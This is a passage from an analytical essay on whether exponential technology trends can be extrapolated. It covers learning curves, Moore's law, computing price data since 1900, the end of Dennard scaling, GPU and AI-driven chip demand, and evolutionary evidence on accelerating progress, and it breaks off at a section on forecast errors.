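where C is a constant and b measures how much producers learn from experience. When production grows exponentially at a rate g, the running total does too, and the cost falls at the rate a + b·g. The data reveal only this sum. Suppose costs fall 10% a year while production grows 20%. Experience could explain all of it (a = 0, b = 0.5) or none (a = 10%, b = 0), and both versions would fit the record perfectly. They would disagree badly about what happens once customers stop buying more.

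To separate the effect of experience from that of time, a researcher needs a period when production did not grow smoothly and falling costs were not the reason people bought more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons for the war, largely regardless of whether their costs were falling. Orders rose steeply and later dropped, so cumulative production stopped growing at a steady exponential rate and its effect could be distinguished from that of time. Across many products, the researchers attributed about half of the fall in unit costs to experience and about half to the passage of time.

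If chips behaved the same way, both sides of the 2003 debate would be partly right. Suppose that chip production doubles and the cost per unit halves every two years, with half of the fall coming from experience. If production then stopped growing, the running total would still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year. After ten years the halving time for cost would be about 3.3 years, and it would gradually approach four. Without growth in demand, the trend would lose up to half its speed, which is serious for anyone who needs the projection to be right over decades, but exponential improvement would continue.

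Chips may not behave like bombers. Also, "the passage of time" is a label for causes nobody measured, such as better machine tools or lessons one factory learned from another. Some of those may have depended on wartime spending too, in which case demand's share was more than half.

### Why replacements are harder to find

A decomposition of a trend will include a factor that is about to run out, often as the largest item. It will tend to miss that factor's replacement, which may be contributing almost nothing yet. In 1950 only about a quarter of 1% of American workers did research, and as late as 1940 fewer than a quarter of adults had finished high school. A nineteenth-century economist looking for something to replace rising investment would have had little reason to pick research or education.

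The method therefore tends toward pessimism, to a degree that depends on how often replacements appear, and the cases here differ on that. Moore correctly forecast that the yearly doubling of components would end, since nothing replaced cleverness in time to sustain it. A similar forecast in the nineteenth century would have been wrong, because something did replace rising investment.

The list of factors isn't fixed. Mollick (2006) explains the growth in transistors per chip with four factors, adding "technical innovation" to Moore's three. The vaguer the category, the harder it is to say whether it can run out. Moore could confidently forecast that cleverness would run out because a CCD has no wasted space. No one can point to a similar limit on "innovation", but nothing guarantees that it will continue.

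Even a good physical reason can stop applying. In the *Semiconductor Digest* interview, Moore repeated his analysis for the day when components could no longer shrink. With only chip size left to increase, he expected transistor counts to double every four or five years, close to the 3.7 years that chip size alone had given in 1975. When the interviewer asked whether cleverness might then drive further improvement, Moore agreed ("Yes, the return of cleverness"), although he had written off that factor two decades earlier.

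Breaking a trend into its sources shows how much growth a replacement would have to supply when some of them run out. To keep components doubling every year after 1975, something new had to supply about 0.4 doublings a year. To keep American growth at 2% once education and the research share level off, something has to add about 1.6 percentage points a year. A reader can ask anyone who expects the trend to continue for a candidate, and for evidence that it could plausibly contribute that much.

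## What happened to the computing trend before and after the dispute?

Economists now have a better record of the century before the 2003 debate and more than twenty years of results since then. Kurzweil's claim was easier to test because he published a curve.

### The break in the 1940s

Kurzweil presented a century of computing as one smoothly accelerating curve, undisturbed by two world wars and the Depression. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly that of a person with a pencil, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds or multiply them in 80. The best machines before the Second World War were ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

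He then estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted price of computing fell in each period. The table shows his rates as halving times, next to the doubling times on Kurzweil's curve at the middle of each period (1922 for the first row). The rates are continuously compounded, so the halving time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

| Period | Yearly price fall (Nordhaus) | Halving time | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve |
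|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years | 37 months |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 39 months | 18 months |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months | 14 months |

Kurzweil's curve implies that computing per dollar grew about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945. At Nordhaus's rate it grew by about 30%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no growth. Nordhaus warns that his data from before 1945 are crude, and a single growth rate for the whole period could hide some progress near the end. The typical machine of the 1940s was over 90 times as fast as that of 1900–39, but the early electronic machines were so expensive that the cost of a calculation fell less than fourfold. Even if Nordhaus's figures were wrong by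 a factor of 100, most of the gap between the two estimates would remain.

His best estimate for the date of the break is 1944, although neighboring years fit the data about as well. Near the end of the Second World War, the yearly fall in the price of computing went from almost nothing to about 45%. The timing doesn't prove that the war caused the change, since relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of a stored program all arrived at about the same time. Still, armies wanted ballistic tables and weapons calculations, and they were willing to pay for machines that no bookkeeper would have bought. If the war did cause the change, it made computing get cheaper faster, which fits Kurzweil's optimism better than his claim that historical events don't affect the curve.

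A double exponential curve is nearly flat at first and then bends upward, so it can seem to fit data that are flat until 1944 and steep afterwards. To tell the two patterns apart, we can check whether growth kept accelerating after the break. It slowed for three decades, then jumped around 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period, whose timing is odd because it came just after the microprocessor was introduced.

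In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, which Rieber quotes, Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967 with one he had recently bought. The first ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars, and the second ran a billion and cost $2,000. If the first cost $3 million, computing per dollar doubled about every 19 months on average. This is strong evidence of enormous growth, which Tuomi had not denied, but a comparison of two machines cannot show whether the growth was smooth. Anyone in the debate could have checked whether it was, because *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), a March 2002 draft of the same study, had already reported the wartime break.

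The postwar record does favor Kurzweil on whether computing power can be measured consistently across such different machines, which Tuomi had doubted. Nordhaus had built an index by linking one benchmark to the next, and he checked it by having a 1.7 GHz Dell perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By that test the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, while the index gave 410 billion, so the index had not drifted much for plain arithmetic.

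Tuomi's doubt is fairer when applied to whole computers. Nordhaus compares price declines for periods starting around 1990. They range from 18% a year in a government index of computers and peripherals, a halving time of 47 months, to 58% a year in his own index, a halving time of 14 months. The rates differ partly because buyers pay for more than calculation. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 cost $218, but the Dell computer built around it cost $809.

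### Why clock speeds stalled

The clearest failed forecast of the period was for clock speed. The semiconductor industry published a shared roadmap of what its technology would have to achieve over the next 15 years. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces the 2001 edition's figures, which rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 5.2 GHz in 2005 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, used figures from the roadmap's 2002 update to extend its clock-speed chart to 2016, according to his source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*. Mainstream desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 GHz, a seventh of the 2001 edition's figure for that year.

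The engineers had tried to allow for a slowdown. Clock speed had been doubling with each generation of chips, and Kahng split this into a 1.4-fold gain from faster transistors and another 1.4-fold gain from doing less work in each clock tick. The second gain was running out, because a tick has to be long enough for a signal to pass through a minimum number of logic gates. The roadmap therefore assumed that clock speed would double about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Moore had used the same method in 1975. The engineers were right that the second gain was about to end, but their forecast still missed badly because the gain from faster transistors failed too.

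Faster transistors were useful only if the chip could get rid of the heat. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to

N · C · V² · f

where N is the number of transistors, C is the electrical capacitance of each, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. In the 1970s the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage, to 0.7 of its previous value. C · V² then falls to about 0.35. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, they can switch 1.4 times as fast, and the power stays the same, since 2 × 0.35 × 1.4 is about 1. This is Dennard scaling, and it made each generation of chips faster without making them hotter.

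Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage. According to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), engineers had difficulty going below about one volt, and the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Kahng's 2002 slides already had the voltage falling to only 0.85 of its previous value per generation. At that rate, C · V² (capacitance times voltage squared) falls to about half its previous value, and doubling the number of transistors uses up the whole saving. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the same arithmetic and concludes that frequency had to stay level.

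Designers had also been increasing speed in a way that could not last. Horowitz (2014) points out that they had raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed and lowered voltages more slowly than it required, so heat per unit of area kept growing. Eventually customers would not accept hotter machines. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identified power consumption as the limit on further growth in performance.

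No shock caused any of this. The falling voltage was a special circumstance that ended while transistors were still shrinking. Neither Tuomi nor Kurzweil had given it much attention.

The industry was slow to correct the roadmap. Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, reports that the industry cut the assumed growth of clock speed from 17% a year in 2001 to 8% in 2007, and that 4% was likely from 2013. Actual speeds were already flattening in 2007, but the planners felt that a forecast of no growth would discourage innovation that other kinds of chips needed. The roadmap was therefore partly a target, which can help sustain a trend, as Jordan's self-fulfilling prophecies do, but is a poor source for other people's forecasts.

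### Transistors, processors and graphics chips since 2003

The end of Dennard scaling hardly affected the growth of transistor counts. They rose from 42 million on the Pentium 4 in 2000 to 54 billion on Nvidia's A100 in 2020, the last figure in Jani's (2021) history of the microprocessor, *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*. That is just over ten doublings in twenty years, almost exactly the rate of the previous three decades. Voronoi's *Moore's Law has held true for more than half a century* puts the average doubling time from 1971 to 2021 at 2.03 years.

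However, the A100 is a different kind of product from the Pentium 4. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of simple processors working in parallel, and Nvidia sells it for data centers at a far higher price than a desktop processor. Charts like Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) plot the highest transistor count of each year, so they include such a change of product without marking it.

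What counts as one chip has also become uncertain. Surf Wiki lists Nvidia's B100 of 2024 at 208 billion transistors, split evenly between two pieces of silicon that work as one. Each piece is about as large as the printing equipment allows. The doubling time since the A100 is 2.1 years if the pieces are counted together, which continues the trend, but 4.2 years if they are counted separately. Larger chips were one of the three sources of growth Moore identified in 1975, and manufacturers have replaced that source, at least for now, by joining chips together.

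Prices are harder to follow. Gargini's *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* gives the industry's own baseline for the earlier trend, in which the cost of each function on a chip fell by 25–30% a year, halving every 23 to 29 months.

In the official US price index, the decline in processor prices appeared to nearly stop after the mid-2000s. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2018) traces much of this to a change in Intel's pricing. Intel used to cut the price of an old chip when a better one arrived, but largely stopped doing so. The official method followed the price of each existing model, so it missed most of the improvement. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel adjusted for performance instead and found that prices fell by more than 40% a year in the period up to 2013, halving in under 16 months. The official index fell by less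 than 10% a year, a rate at which halving takes over six years.

The trend in retail prices was closer to the gloomier figure. Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011) tracked advertised prices of computer parts in Canada, with updates until January 2021. By then processor speed per dollar was flat, memory per dollar was doubling every 53 months, and hard-drive capacity per dollar was falling. These are one person's figures for ordinary PCs, and his fit gives most weight to the last 18 months. He also gave every Core i7 the same speed rating per clock cycle, so per-cycle improvements between generations of that chip did not count. Rieber measured instructions per second per dollar and found that the exponential trend continued after clock speeds stalled, at least for several years.

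The fastest progress moved to GPUs. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years overall, and about every two years for the GPUs machine-learning researchers typically used. The overall doubling time is close to the industry's older halving time for cost per function, but far longer than on Kurzweil's curve, where it had fallen to 14 months by 2000 and should have reached 11 months by 2021.

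### The third dimension

Kurzweil expected computing to move from flat chips to three-dimensional ones once transistors stopped shrinking, and he thought circuits made of carbon nanotubes (rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms) were a leading candidate. Memory chips made the move first. According to Surf Wiki, a flash-memory package that Micron produced in 2022 holds 5.3 trillion transistors. It stacks 16 chips, each with 232 layers of memory cells, for a total of 3,712 layers.

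Memory suits stacking because most of its cells are idle at any moment and produce little heat. Logic circuits are busier, and heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones, so the heat problem that ended Dennard scaling returns. IRDS (2016), the successor to the old industry roadmap, projected that chip dimensions would level off around 2024 and that the transition to three-dimensional integration would come only after that.

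Nanotube circuits are still experimental. A Stanford group built a simple computer from 178 nanotube transistors in 2013, and an MIT group built a processor with more than 14,000 in 2019. That is fast growth, but the MIT processor had only about three times as many transistors as Intel's 8080 of 1974. Kling had asked why a successor to transistor shrinking should improve at the same rate. To catch up, nanotubes would have to improve much faster than that, because they started far behind silicon transistors, which kept improving.

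Kurzweil deserves only limited credit for predicting the direction in which chips would grow, because a flat chip has only one dimension left to grow into. The difficult part was predicting which technology would make that growth possible, and when.

### The cost of keeping up

Transistor counts kept doubling because the industry put far more work into each doubling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They found that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density had grown at a steady 35% a year, so output per researcher must have fallen by nearly 7% a year, or by half every ten years.

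If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would increase the density of today's chips by about 2% a year (35% divided by 18), so it would double in 35 years instead of two.

This counts against Kurzweil's model, in which constant spending produces exponential growth and rising spending makes that growth accelerate. The industry's effort rose rapidly, but growth did not accelerate. Better computers may well speed up chip design, as he argues, since engineers could hardly lay out 54 billion transistors by hand. But the remaining problems got harder about as fast as the effort grew.

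The result supports half of Tuomi's case by confirming that the trend depended on growth in research staff that can't continue forever. No industry can multiply its research staff by 18 every few decades without running out of people. But this was also true in 1985, and the trend continued. Like Jones's accounts of American growth, the finding shows what must keep rising but not how long it can do so.

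### Is AI the next rescue?

The money to pay those researchers depends on demand for chips. Sales of personal computers and then of smartphones stopped growing during the 2010s, and demand from artificial intelligence (AI) has since become the main source of growth for chip makers. TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3* says that chips specialized for work such as neural networks produced the big advances of the decade to 2021 and revived a nearly dead market for new processor companies. AI demand looks much like another item for Tuomi's list.

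The early history fits Kurzweil's market argument well. Video games had made powerful GPUs cheap. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose results led many others to adopt neural networks and buy more GPUs. A product that had become cheap through one market now had a much larger one, without the kind of luck the first mammals had when the dinosaurs died. Tuomi could reply that users found this market, as he had said users do, and that the makers of gaming cards did not plan it.

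In 2026 the market fit Kurzweil's account less well, because buyers were paying more for memory. In January the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 55–60% in a single quarter, as memory makers gave priority to servers. A month earlier, Micron had announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers in order to supply larger customers. At the rate Blok measured, a price rise of that size would cancel about three years of progress in memory per dollar.

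Higher prices can pay for new factories, so the shortage may be a temporary departure from the trend. It could also end in a glut, as the chip boom of 1983 did.

Moore's ceiling on the industry's size, 1% of world output, gives a rough idea of how much room this rescue has. In December 2025 the industry's statistics body, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, forecast chip sales of about $975 billion for 2026, over 25% more than in 2025. That would be about 0.8% of world output, which is around $120 trillion. This share is just under Moore's ceiling and far below the 10% that the industry's old trend implied for about 2025. If sales grew 25% a year and world output 5%, the share would pass 1% within about a year and a half and 2% within about six years.

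Tuomi expected buyers to start asking what computing was worth to them once it exceeded a couple of percent of the economy. The end he expected has not come yet. Open-source software, his other reason for expecting it, now runs most servers and smartphones, and chips have kept growing anyway. But the current boom depends on a few companies continuing to spend heavily on data centers, which is just the kind of special circumstance he described, and the next few years will be a better test of his view than the last twenty.

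### Choosing the measure before or after the result

Someone who wants to declare a winner can find a suitable measure.

| Measure | Who used it, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Moore, 1965 | Doubled every two years from 2000 to 2020 |
| Clock speed | Kurzweil, 2005 | Roughly doubled from 2001 to 2016; the 2001 roadmap implied 17-fold growth |
| Calculations per dollar | Kurzweil, 2001 | Doubled every 2.5 years on GPUs from 2006 to 2021 |
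| Researchers needed per doubling | Bloom and colleagues, 2020 | Rose about 18-fold from the early 1970s |

Kurzweil already preferred price-performance as a measure in 2001, before clock speeds stalled. It is a sensible choice, because customers care more about what a computer can do for the money than about how fast its clock runs. However, his 2005 book claimed that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially, and that claim failed for clock speed, which he had chosen to plot himself.

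Nobody in the 2003 debate said that GPUs would take over from desktop processors, so the choice to continue the trend with GPUs was made later. Kurzweil's theory allows such a change, since it concerns whatever machine calculates most cheaply, and his chart already included five changes of technology. The risk is that a defender of the trend can search all the new hardware for the fastest-improving kind. Chips for neural networks make this easy, because they get much of their speed from less precise arithmetic. An 8-bit calculation takes less work than a 32-bit one, so a chart that counts them equally will show faster progress than the older measure would.

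Tuomi had the opposite problem of naming no measure, rate or date, so his supporters can cite clock speeds and his critics can cite transistor counts.

A fairer comparison is between the GPU record for 2006 to 2021 and the forecasts that simple rules available in 2003 would have given. Actual growth was six doublings, or 64-fold. Moore's two-year doubling time, carried over from transistors to calculations per dollar, gives 7.5 doublings, a forecast almost three times too high. Kurzweil's accelerating curve gives nearly 15 doublings, a forecast about 400 times too high.

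## Does biological evolution support the comparison?

Kurzweil's claim that the progression of evolution did not depend on the impact that ended the dinosaurs could mean two things. The first is that some overall measure of life's progress would have followed much the same path without the impact. We could check this by looking for a change in the measure around the time of the impact. The second is that evolution would sooner or later have produced a particular result, such as a species that builds computers, whichever animals had survived. This is harder to check, because we would need to see evolution run more than once.

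Kurzweil writes that evolution increases "order", meaning information that fits a purpose, but he gives no unit for measuring it. He also writes that asteroid crises temporarily add to the chaos but end up "deepening" order. If that is right, evolution would have gone more slowly without asteroid impacts, so its progress did depend on impacts in general, even if not on that one.

### Gould and Conway Morris

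The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that small accidents decide the course of evolution. His main case was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 500 million years old. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, explains that three paleontologists had re-examined the fossils and found a wider range of body plans than all living animals have. Gould thought that nobody who saw the animals alive could have picked the survivors. One of them, a two-inch swimmer called *Pikaia*, looked like an early relative of the vertebrates. If its kind had died out, there might have been no fish, dinosaurs or people. Gould imagined replaying the tape of life and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again.

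Paleontologists have since found that many of the oddest Burgess animals were relatives of living groups. This weakens Gould's claim about how many body plans disappeared, but it leaves open whether anyone could have predicted which animals would survive.

Simon Conway Morris, one of the three who re-examined the fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. He points to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. Many bacteria, for example, swim by using a motor to rotate a whip-like tail called the flagellum. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, Conway Morris (2010) notes that archaea, which look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life, evolved a flagellar motor independently. He takes such cases to mean that evolution can proceed in many ways but has few possible outcomes, so a replay would differ mainly in its details.

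It is hard to say how common convergence is, because striking matches attract more attention than failures to match. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) gives an example of partial convergence. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but the bird uses its beak and the lemur its teeth and a long finger.

The aye-aye would count as a success for Kurzweil, since he does not forecast which device will do the calculating. Gould could therefore be right about the details of evolution while Kurzweil is right about its overall progress. But a projection also needs a timescale, and convergence provides little evidence for one. Conway Morris could cite the motors of bacteria and archaea as examples of convergence even if they had evolved half a billion years apart.

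### Two jumps in body size

Body size is a crude stand-in for progress, but researchers can measure it from fossils. *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (Payne, Boyer and colleagues, 2009) uses 93 records of the largest known fossils from each period. The maximum volume grew by about 16 orders of magnitude, or 53 doublings, an average of one every 66 million years.

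About three quarters of the growth came in two jumps that together took up less than a fifth of life's history, so it was far less steady than that.

| Period | Growth in maximum volume | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.9 billion years ago | about a million-fold | too sudden to measure |
| The next billion years or so | almost none | none |
| 600 to 450 million years ago | about a million-fold | 7.5 million years |
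| 450 million years ago to today | about a thousand-fold | 45 million years |

The date of the earlier jump is uncertain because the fossil used to date it, a coiled ribbon called *Grypania*, may have been a mat of microbes. If so, the jump could have come as late as 1.6 billion years ago, but it would be nearly the same size.

The impact that killed the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, is barely visible on this scale. The maximum volume of animals has grown only about 30-fold in the past 450 million years, and neither the largest dinosaurs nor the blue whale added much to the range. *Origin of the cell nucleus, mitosis and sex* makes a similar case for innovations, arguing that mass extinctions never eliminated a whole phylum (a main division of life, such as the mollusks), so they led to replacements within phyla and never to new phyla. On both counts, Kurzweil seems to be right about the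 impact.

The jumps did depend on other circumstances. The earlier one required the eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus, and the later one required bodies made of many such cells. Each jump came at about the same time as a rise in atmospheric oxygen, or slightly after. Payne and colleagues cite estimates that oxygen was below 0.1% of its present level before the first rise and between 1% and 10% for a long time afterwards. The new body plans were not enough by themselves. The oldest definite fossil of a many-celled eukaryote, a red alga, is about 1.2 billion years old, and such organisms did not become large until some 600 million years later.

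Kurzweil could reply that life made this oxygen itself, through photosynthesis, much as he thinks the chip industry made its own markets. But chemical reactions at the Earth's surface kept using up the oxygen, and according to *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, the seas lacked lasting oxygen long after the air had some. So even if evolution produced the oxygen it needed, it didn't determine when that oxygen became available.

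The link between oxygen and size is also less simple than the dates suggest. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes an experiment in which 20 populations of a simple many-celled organism evolved for about 800 generations. They readily evolved larger sizes when they had plenty of oxygen or could not use it at all, but intermediate levels limited their size. A modest rise in oxygen may therefore have helped keep life small during the long plateau. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* adds that removing an environmental barrier can explain the timing of an innovation, but not how it arose.

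### Mammals after the impact

The impact mattered much more to mammals. They had lived alongside dinosaurs for over 100 million years and had mostly stayed small. Smith, Boyer and colleagues (2010), in *The evolution of maximum body size of terrestrial mammals*, write that the extinction "opened the door" to their later diversification. According to Science News' *Mammal size maxed out after dinos' demise*, the team looked for the largest known species in 32 mammal orders at various times and found that maximum size grew almost exponentially for about 20 million years. The University of New Mexico's *UNM researchers explore evolution of world's mammals* reports that mammals became about a thousand times bigger, which is ten doublings, or one every two million years.

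The maximum size of land mammals grew during the first 20 million years after the asteroid impact, then leveled off, and has stayed about the same for the last 40 million years. An extrapolation from those first 20 million years would predict that land mammals today are about a million times larger than they are. An extrapolation made just before the impact would have missed the growth.

The growth was surprisingly regular while it lasted. Smith and colleagues found similar rates, paths and upper limits on different continents and among animals with different diets. This looks like the kind of predictability Conway Morris describes, although the continents were not fully independent cases, because their mammals were related and some moved between them.

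So the shock determined when mammals started growing larger, while something more general set the rate and the limit. Kurzweil could say that mammals only took over roles dinosaurs had already filled, and that on land they never matched the largest dinosaurs. That defense is fair if the measure is the size of the largest animal, but weaker if what matters is producing a species that builds computers, since the only one we know of is a mammal. Dinosaurs lived for over 150 million years and left no sign of technology. But crows, which descend from dinosaurs, make simple tools, so it is hard to be confident about what would have happened without the impact.

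### Driven and passive trends

A rising maximum doesn't prove that evolution favors larger or more complex organisms. In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea, who later co-wrote the 2009 body-size study, distinguished driven trends from passive ones. In a driven trend, lineages tend to change in one direction, so the whole range of organisms shifts. In a passive trend, each lineage is as likely to shrink as to grow, but none can shrink below some limit, such as the smallest volume that can hold a working cell. Life started near that limit, so its range of sizes could expand only upward.

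Gould compared this to a drunk staggering between a wall and a gutter. The drunk has no preference for the gutter but eventually falls into it because the wall blocks the other way.

Biologists can tell a driven trend from a passive one by checking whether the minimum also rises, as it normally would in a driven trend. They can also compare ancestors with descendants in lineages well away from the lower limit. If increases and decreases are about equally common there, the trend is probably passive. Bacteria are still tiny and very numerous, which suggests that the overall growth in maximum size was at least partly passive.

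In a passive trend with a constant number of lineages, the logarithm of the maximum size grows with the square root of time, so growth is fast at first and then slows. Under this rule, nearly 11 of the 16 orders of magnitude by which life's maximum size increased should have come in the 1.6 billion years before the earlier jump, but only about one did. Payne and colleagues therefore reject a single passive process, though variation may have spread passively after each jump until it reached a new upper limit.

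Passive spread can also produce exponential growth if the number of lineages grows exponentially. Let that number be e^(λt) after a time t, let x be a lineage's logarithmic distance above its starting size, and let σ measure how fast sizes vary. The expected number of lineages beyond x is then roughly

e^(λt) · e^(−x²/(2σ²t))

The largest lineage is near the point where this number falls to one, which is

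x = σ·t·√(2λ)

The logarithm of the maximum size is then proportional to time, so the maximum grows exponentially even though no lineage tends to grow. Mammals were diversifying quickly after the impact, so this could explain part of the near-exponential growth in their maximum size. Such a trend slows once the number of species stops rising.

Randomness is probably only part of the explanation. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* argues that physical and biological constraints have given the evolution of body shape a direction, citing repeated convergence as evidence.

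Computing is much more clearly a driven trend than evolution. Engineers try to make each new chip calculate more cheaply than the last, and buyers abandon the old ones, whereas bacteria still live alongside more complex organisms. This gives Kurzweil a better reason to expect steady progress in computing than in evolution, but it is a reason to rely on the chip industry's own record instead of the biological comparison.

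### Replaying evolution in bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started an experiment that made it possible to replay the tape of life on a small scale, which Gould had thought nobody could do. He founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and fed them a little glucose every day. His laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive it later.

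The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations none of the populations evolved the ability to use it, although each had undergone billions of mutations. By generation 31,500 one population contained cells that could, and after generation 33,000 that population grew to several times its former size.

Blount thought the ability might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations particular to that population. If it depended on earlier mutations, bacteria from later generations should be more likely to evolve it again. He and his colleagues tested this by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history. In one experiment they let the bacteria evolve for about 3,700 more generations under the original conditions.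 In two others they spread large numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the food and waited several weeks.

| Replay | Successes from before generation 20,000 | Successes from generation 20,000 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Continued evolution | 0 of 12 | 4 of 60 |
| Plates, 59 days | 0 of 40 | 5 of 300 |
| Plates, 45 days | 0 of 800 | 8 of 2,000 |

The largest experiment's result was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.08), but the combined result of all three was highly significant (p < 0.0001). At least one earlier mutation had evidently made the later step easier. But only 17 of the 2,360 later replays succeeded, so the step was unlikely even for a population with the right history.

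*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that history can matter this much because some mutations help only if certain others are already present, so the order in which they arrive affects what can evolve next. Blount and colleagues also cite work by Leon and others, which found that using citrate was slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, became harmful as the bacteria adapted to glucose, and later became slightly beneficial again. By then fewer strong competitors were arising, so the weak citrate users had time to improve.

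The other 11 populations still could not use citrate after 65,000 generations. If we had watched only the successful one, its breakthrough might have looked like the natural next step. Other researchers have since obtained citrate-using mutants without that population's history, but only under prolonged, intense selection for that ability.

Conway Morris could cite the experiment's more predictable results. All 12 populations evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness, meaning success in competition with their ancestor. In a related test, researchers moved bacteria from each population to a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness on it varied widely at first, but after 1,000 generations most of the differences had disappeared. Across the 51 studies that Blount and colleagues reviewed, close relatives often evolved in similar ways, and outcomes tended to differ more the longer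 the lineages had been separated.

Fitness improved quickly at first and then more slowly, which is the opposite of accelerating returns. Kurzweil could object that a flask with the same food every day is nothing like the open, changing environment his law requires. That objection is reasonable, but it means the law depends on a special circumstance of its own, a supply of new opportunities.

### Charts of milestones

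Kurzweil's main evidence that evolution speeds up is the timing of its milestones. In his account, the first cells took billions of years, major changes during the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, humanoids took millions and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. He continues the sequence through stone tools and the printing press to cell phones. Such lists form a fairly straight line that slopes towards the present when the age of each milestone is plotted against the wait until the next one, with both on logarithmic scales.

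The biologist P. Z. Myers, among others, has objected that people who draw up these lists include too many recent events. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose one important event happens every million years, with no acceleration at all, and the chance that an event gets onto the list is one million years divided by its age. The expected number of listed events between the ages of a and 10a is then

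∫ (1/s) ds from a to 10a = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

whatever the value of a. The list would contain as many events from 10–100 million years ago as from 100–1,000 million years ago, although the older period had ten times as many. The gaps between listed events would shrink in proportion to their age, producing the same straight line as real acceleration.

The milestones also differ in kind. The Cambrian explosion produced most of the main animal body plans, while the arrival of *Homo sapiens* added one species of ape. A list that also counted each new trilobite species would look very different.

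Comparing lists written at different dates could test for this bias. If evolution were accelerating towards some moment, a careful list from 1800 should point to the same moment as a list from 2000. If the pattern comes from favoring recent events, each list will point to roughly the year it was written.

Another check is to define a milestone in advance. If we count million-fold jumps in maximum body size, the first came about 1.6 billion years after the start of the fossil record, and the next began 1.3 billion years after that. No other has occurred in the last 450 million years. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they shorten far less than those on Kurzweil's list. His case is stronger for recent technology, which has changed faster in the last two centuries than in the Stone Age.

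### Special circumstances without a steady rate

Biology strongly supports the first half of Kurzweil's reply. Growth in body size depended on oxygen and new kinds of cells, mammals needed the dinosaurs to die out, and the bacteria needed the right earlier mutations. None of these dependencies meant evolution as a whole was about to stop.

Biological evolution offers very little support for a steady rate. Maximum body size rose in jumps separated by long periods of slow growth or none, and even the most regular cases, mammal size and bacterial fitness, leveled off or slowed. In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) argue that most of life's key innovations were likely to happen once life had begun, given enough time and suitable habitat. Even if they are right, their argument gives Kurzweil no basis for predicting a date.

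At its average growth rate, life's maximum size would have doubled about 15 times during the billion-year plateau. A technology that doubles every two years would miss as many doublings if it stood still for 30 years. Life's maximum size eventually grew again, but a technology forecast that left out such a pause would be too high by a factor of about 33,000.

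## How can a forecast count shocks explicitly?

A forecaster can allow for pauses and crashes without being able to predict them. The simplest way is to measure how far similar past forecasts missed and put an error band of that width around the new one. Other methods change the central forecast, for example by letting the trend fade or giving it a yearly chance of ending.

### Learning from old forecast errors

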